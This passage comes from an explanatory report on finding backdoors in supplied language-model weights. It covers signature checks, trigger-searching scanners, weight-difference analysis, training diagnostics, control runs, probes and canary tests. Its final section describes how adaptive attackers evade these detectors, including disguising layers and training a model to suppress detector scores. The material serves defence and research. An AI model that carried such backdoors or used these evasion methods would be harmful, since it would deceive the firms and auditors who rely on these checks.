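A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If a well-known publisher lists the hash of its model, the firm can calculate the hash of its own copy in minutes and compare the two. A digital signature also proves that the holder of a particular key approved the file. These checks detect an altered copy published under a famous name, one of the scenarios that Kurita and colleagues describe. The firm should get the hash or key from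 a separate source, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

Neither check shows that the weights are harmless. A malicious supplier can sign its own file, and an honest supplier can sign a model that learned a backdoor from tampered web text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends provenance checks as one of several layers of defence. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, spent several years looking for ways to find backdoors in finished models.

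If the supplier modified a public model, the firm can compare the file with the original, as Fine-mixing requires. This comparison is impossible if the supplier pretrained the model from scratch, because there is no original.

### Scanners that look for a trigger

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights and is fast, but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

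The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) narrows this search by making the model repeat some of its training text. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. The scanner prompts the model with only the markers of its chat format, collects the output, and picks out strings that could be triggers. It then tests whether each string draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable, as a trigger does.

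Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

The user needs the weights to run the scanner, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

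BAIT, another scanner, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It starts the model's answer with each word or word part in the vocabulary and checks how the answer continues after a range of harmless prompts. If the opening belongs to a planted response, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same text every time, even without the trigger, whereas the continuations of an ordinary opening vary. BAIT works with black-box access if the service reveals the model's probabilities.

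Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested how well a user who has the weights, but no clean version of the model, could find the trigger for a particular harmful behaviour. They made about 800 backdoored models. Their simplest method inserts about 24,000 candidate words or word parts into 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears.

| Method | Language models tested | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
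|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Detected 36 of 41 | None among 13 clean models |
| BAIT | 153 models of 8 designs | ROC-AUC 0.98, against about 0.61 for older methods | Depend on the chosen cut-off |
| ToxScreen look-up | 1 to 70 billion weights | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Many harmless strings scored highly in some models |

Microsoft's announcement says only that false alarms are rare. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 out of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 13 clean models were tested. That is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none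 of the 13. Even a low rate matters when backdoors are rare. If one download in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 2% of clean files, it will flag about 20 clean files for every backdoored one.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, which means that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. BAIT did much worse on models that write code. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it gave false alarms and recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models with seven billion weights, even when the researchers supplied the correct first token. Clean code also has many predictable continuations, which may partly explain the poor results.

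The ToxScreen researchers also put the real trigger into the list of candidates, so their figures show whether the method recognises a trigger, not whether it would find one. Testing the list of 24,000 strings already requires 3.6 million answers per model, and testing every pair of those strings would mean 576 million candidates. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that make the model misbehave, which nobody had planted.

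Such strings make a positive result hard to interpret. In one eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the median harmless candidate overcame the model's refusals 53% of the time. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans". A firm that finds one should probably reject the model, but the weakness doesn't prove that the supplier is malicious.

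Hughes and colleagues also compared the models on ordinary benchmarks. Average performance hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed by up to 10% from those of clean models with otherwise identical training. A user without such a clean model would struggle to use this signal.

A scanner can sometimes narrow the search without finding a working trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoored Llama-2 model with seven billion weights and returned phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they were close enough to the real trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, that a person could have guessed it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its method recovers triggers better than older search methods, particularly for a three-token phrase,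 in models with up to four billion weights.

All these scanners rely on the file already containing a working backdoor, so a scan before training would probably miss dormant attacks such as FAB and Poison-then-Hide. The firm could scan again after training, although Microsoft's method might work less well if fine-tuning had weakened the model's memory of the poisoned examples.

### Reading a trigger from the supplier's fine-tuning

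Khilar's method examines the fine-tuning that the attacker did before releasing the file, without running the suspect model. It requires a trusted copy of the base model that the attacker started from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. The clean versions can have been fine-tuned on other tasks.

The method subtracts a trusted reference from the suspect weights and asks how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. For a matrix difference *D* and a token that reaches that layer as the list of numbers *x*, the score is the length of *Dx*. Some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version, so the method compares each score with the same token's scores in the clean versions:

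*z* = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose *D* turns (1, 0) into (0.03, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.01). If the input for "the" is (1, 0) and the input for "ledger" is (0, 1), their scores are 0.03 and 0.01. In the clean versions, "the" averages 0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and "ledger" averages 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The *z* values are 0.5 for "the" and 6 for "ledger". The change for "ledger" is therefore far more unusual, even though fine-tuning changed the model's handling of "the" more.

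In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in SmolLM2 with 360 million weights and GPT-2-medium. Preparing the base model for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens took less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the auditor can reuse the result to check other suspect models.

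The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a different learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test. Six clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate in practice reliably.

The experiments used one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion weights. Khilar cites another detector that examines only weights, whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at seven billion. This is consistent with TrojAI's experience. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

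The billing firm could use this method if its supplier had fine-tuned a public model on medical text, but not if the supplier had pretrained the model from scratch. Subtracting the downloaded weights from the firm's own fine-tuned weights wouldn't help either, because the difference shows only what training on the firm's letters changed. A backdoor that was already in the download and didn't change would cancel out.

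### Watching the training run

A few measurements besides the loss and validation accuracy can show why a network is doing badly, and some could also expose data traps.

| Check | How the user measures it | Extra cost | Attack it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and validation accuracy | Score the training and reserved examples | Almost none | Severe sabotage |
| Share of inactive units | Count units that output zero on a large batch | One pass without training | Reordered random weights |
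| Gradient size by layer | Calculate the length of each layer's gradient | Small | Layers that cannot learn |
| Gradient per example | Compare each example's gradient with the rest of its batch | Considerable | Data traps |
| Distance from the initial weights | Compare saved weights with the current ones | Storage for a second copy | Weights that had memorised random labels |

The timing of peak validation accuracy can be as informative as its height. In one of Grosse and colleagues' milder attacks on LeNet, the networks usually did best near the start and got worse with training. In an attack on Fashion-MNIST, they needed about 50 more passes through the training data than normal to reach their best accuracy. Either pattern could have an innocent cause, such as a poor learning rate, but it would justify looking inside the network.

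Counting inactive units would quickly reveal the reordering attack. If only four units in a layer of 49 stay active, 92% are inactive, whereas with an ordinary random draw most units respond to at least some examples. The count works best for ReLU units. It is a poor way to find a small hidden mechanism, because a network that nobody has tampered with can also have a few inactive units.

By measuring the gradient size in each layer, the user could see that a blocked layer isn't learning. But gradients near zero are normal once a network fits its training data, so the first few training steps are the most informative.

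Detecting data traps requires a different measurement, each example's share of the batch's summed gradient lengths, because one example can produce an enormous gradient while most of the network has normal ones. Suppose a batch contains 31 letters with gradients of length 1 and one letter that sets off a trap and has a gradient of length 1,000. That letter accounts for 97% of the total, compared with about 3% in an even batch. The software has to calculate a separate gradient for each letter, as in DP-SGD. An unusual but harmless letter can also produce a large gradient, so the firm should check whether the jump changed one group of weights that then stopped responding.

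How far training moves the weights from their initial values is harder to interpret on its own. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weights that had first been trained to memorise random labels moved much less than randomly initialised weights. But fine-tuning normally moves good pretrained weights only a short distance too, so the user needs a comparable clean run to know what distance to expect.

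Software can automatically warn the user about many of these symptoms, such as inactive units or vanishing gradients. A warning can lead the user to check the initial weights sooner than the usual search for bugs would, but it doesn't show whether the cause is sabotage or a mistake in the settings.

### A control run

A control run repeats the training with the same data and settings but initial weights from an independent source. If only the original weights give poor results, they are probably the cause. A single pair of runs may mislead, because untampered random weights sometimes train badly too.

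Suppose a user trains a small image classifier five times with initial weights from a suspect library, using a different random seed each time, and five times with initial weights from other software. The test accuracies are as follows.

| Source of the weights | Five runs |
|---|---|
| Suspect library | 45%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 53% |
| Independent software | 60%, 89%, 90%, 90%, 91% |

A user who had made only the runs with 53% and 60% might have blamed bad luck. With all ten runs, the 60% looks like an unlucky honest run, and every run from the suspect library is worse. If the source made no difference, the chance that the suspect library would get all five of the lowest results is one in 252, or 0.4%. With only three runs from each source, the chance that it would get the three lowest is one in 20.

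If the supplier has provided only one set of random weights, the user can compare it with 19 fresh sets. Training the supplied set five times would vary the order of the examples but not the starting point. An ordinary set has a 5% chance of being the worst of the 20, so a single terrible result could still be bad luck. Testing more sets from the supplier, if they are available, gives better evidence about the supplier.

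Grosse and colleagues could do 50 runs per setting because their networks were small. For a network that trains in ten minutes, ten runs take less than two hours.

The billing firm can repeat its fine-tuning with different letter orders and new output layers, which takes little computation. The repeated runs show how much its results normally vary, but they all start from the supplier's weights. A proper control would require another pretraining run with the same data and settings, which the supplier may not disclose. That run would also take too much computation for the firm. If its letters average 300 tokens, its three passes cover about 16 million tokens, and pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take roughly 60,000 times as much computation.

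The firm can still compare its model with one from another supplier. If the two models score 91% and 92%, the firm has little reason to worry about severe sabotage.

### Testing the finished model

The firm should run the same safety tests after fine-tuning as before, since attacks such as FAB become active only during fine-tuning. To have a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once, the firm needs to examine 29 answers if the behaviour appears in 10% of answers, 299 if it appears in 1%, and 2,995 if it appears in 0.1%.

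With LoRA, FAB's advertisement appeared in 8.8% of answers after training on medical questions, so checking 33 answers would usually be enough to find it. After training on programming tasks, it appeared in only 0.2%, so the user would need to check about 1,500. These calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask. They don't apply to a behaviour that needs a trigger.

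If the firm runs the model on its own machines, it can also monitor the model's internal activity while the model answers. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of that activity and raises an alarm when the sum is too high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when artificially backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers had built the probes without examples of the trigger. With such a probe, the firm doesn't have to find the trigger before an attacker uses it, but somebody must be ready to stop the model when the alarm sounds.

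To test for leakage, the firm can plant marker examples in its training data. It writes 200 imaginary letters with replies, puts a random eight-digit number in each reply, and randomly chooses 100 of the letter-reply pairs for training. Afterwards, it ranks each number against 999 other random numbers by the probability the model assigns to them in the same place. A number left out of training has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If 40 of the 100 training markers rank first and none of the others do, the model has clearly memorised some of its training data.

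This test takes little work and can show memorisation without a clean model for comparison. To find out whether the supplier's weights made the memorisation worse, the firm would have to repeat the training from other weights. Each marker should appear in the training data as often as a real letter does, because a model memorises repeated text more easily.

Markers should be best at detecting attacks that increase memorisation generally. Wen and colleagues' altered weights also exposed records that the supplier hadn't chosen, so they might expose markers too. A data trap is much harder to detect with markers. Feng and Tramèr's traps captured 16 texts in a run with 5,452 training questions. If 100 of those questions had been markers, the chance that 16 randomly captured texts included at least one marker would have been only about 26%. Even if a marker were captured, it would be in the weights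 and might not affect the model's answers.

To find data traps, the firm should subtract the downloaded weights from the trained ones, as the supplier would, and look for units whose weights changed by a large multiple of one training example. This is easier for the firm than for the supplier because the firm has all its training examples and can search them for a match. It should run this check before publishing the model or giving anyone else access to the weights.

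### Attackers who know the check

Most published tests use attackers who don't try to evade the check. A supplier can read the same papers as the user, so tests against attackers who adapt are better evidence.

Khilar ran several such tests. An attacker who left the early layers unchanged escaped detection in only two of 14 cases, and one who also disguised those layers with clean training escaped in two of 12. But the method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker planted the backdoor deeper and disguised more layers. It also failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to keep Khilar's score low for the trigger, and in these the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged.

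In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more places in the weights, but not in the final result. Reporting the best candidate from every place might therefore recover the trigger, but Khilar didn't test how many false alarms that would cause.

Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoors less conspicuous by keeping the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts close to that of a clean model. This weakened backdoors that switch off refusals, which worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary training. Backdoors that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding models with eight billion weights, which the training ruined. The study did not test whether detectors missed the backdoors.

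The evidence for the main scanners is weaker on this point. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers that an attacker has trained to ignore near matches. BAIT already misses a newer type of backdoor, described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), that makes a model misbehave when the input reaches a certain length. BAIT either found no planted response in these models or returned an unrelated one, and it flagged none of the clean models either. Most of the image defences that Jin and colleagues tested also performed poorly against their newer attack.

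Better scanners can make attacks harder, but the cryptographic backdoors described earlier show that no efficient scanner can catch every attack. Some checks are harder to evade because they measure something the attack needs. A data trap needs a large gradient to switch itself off, so a supplier who makes the gradient less conspicuous also makes the trap less reliable. Similarly, sabotage that lowers accuracy will show up in a good control run, even if the supplier knows the user will do one.
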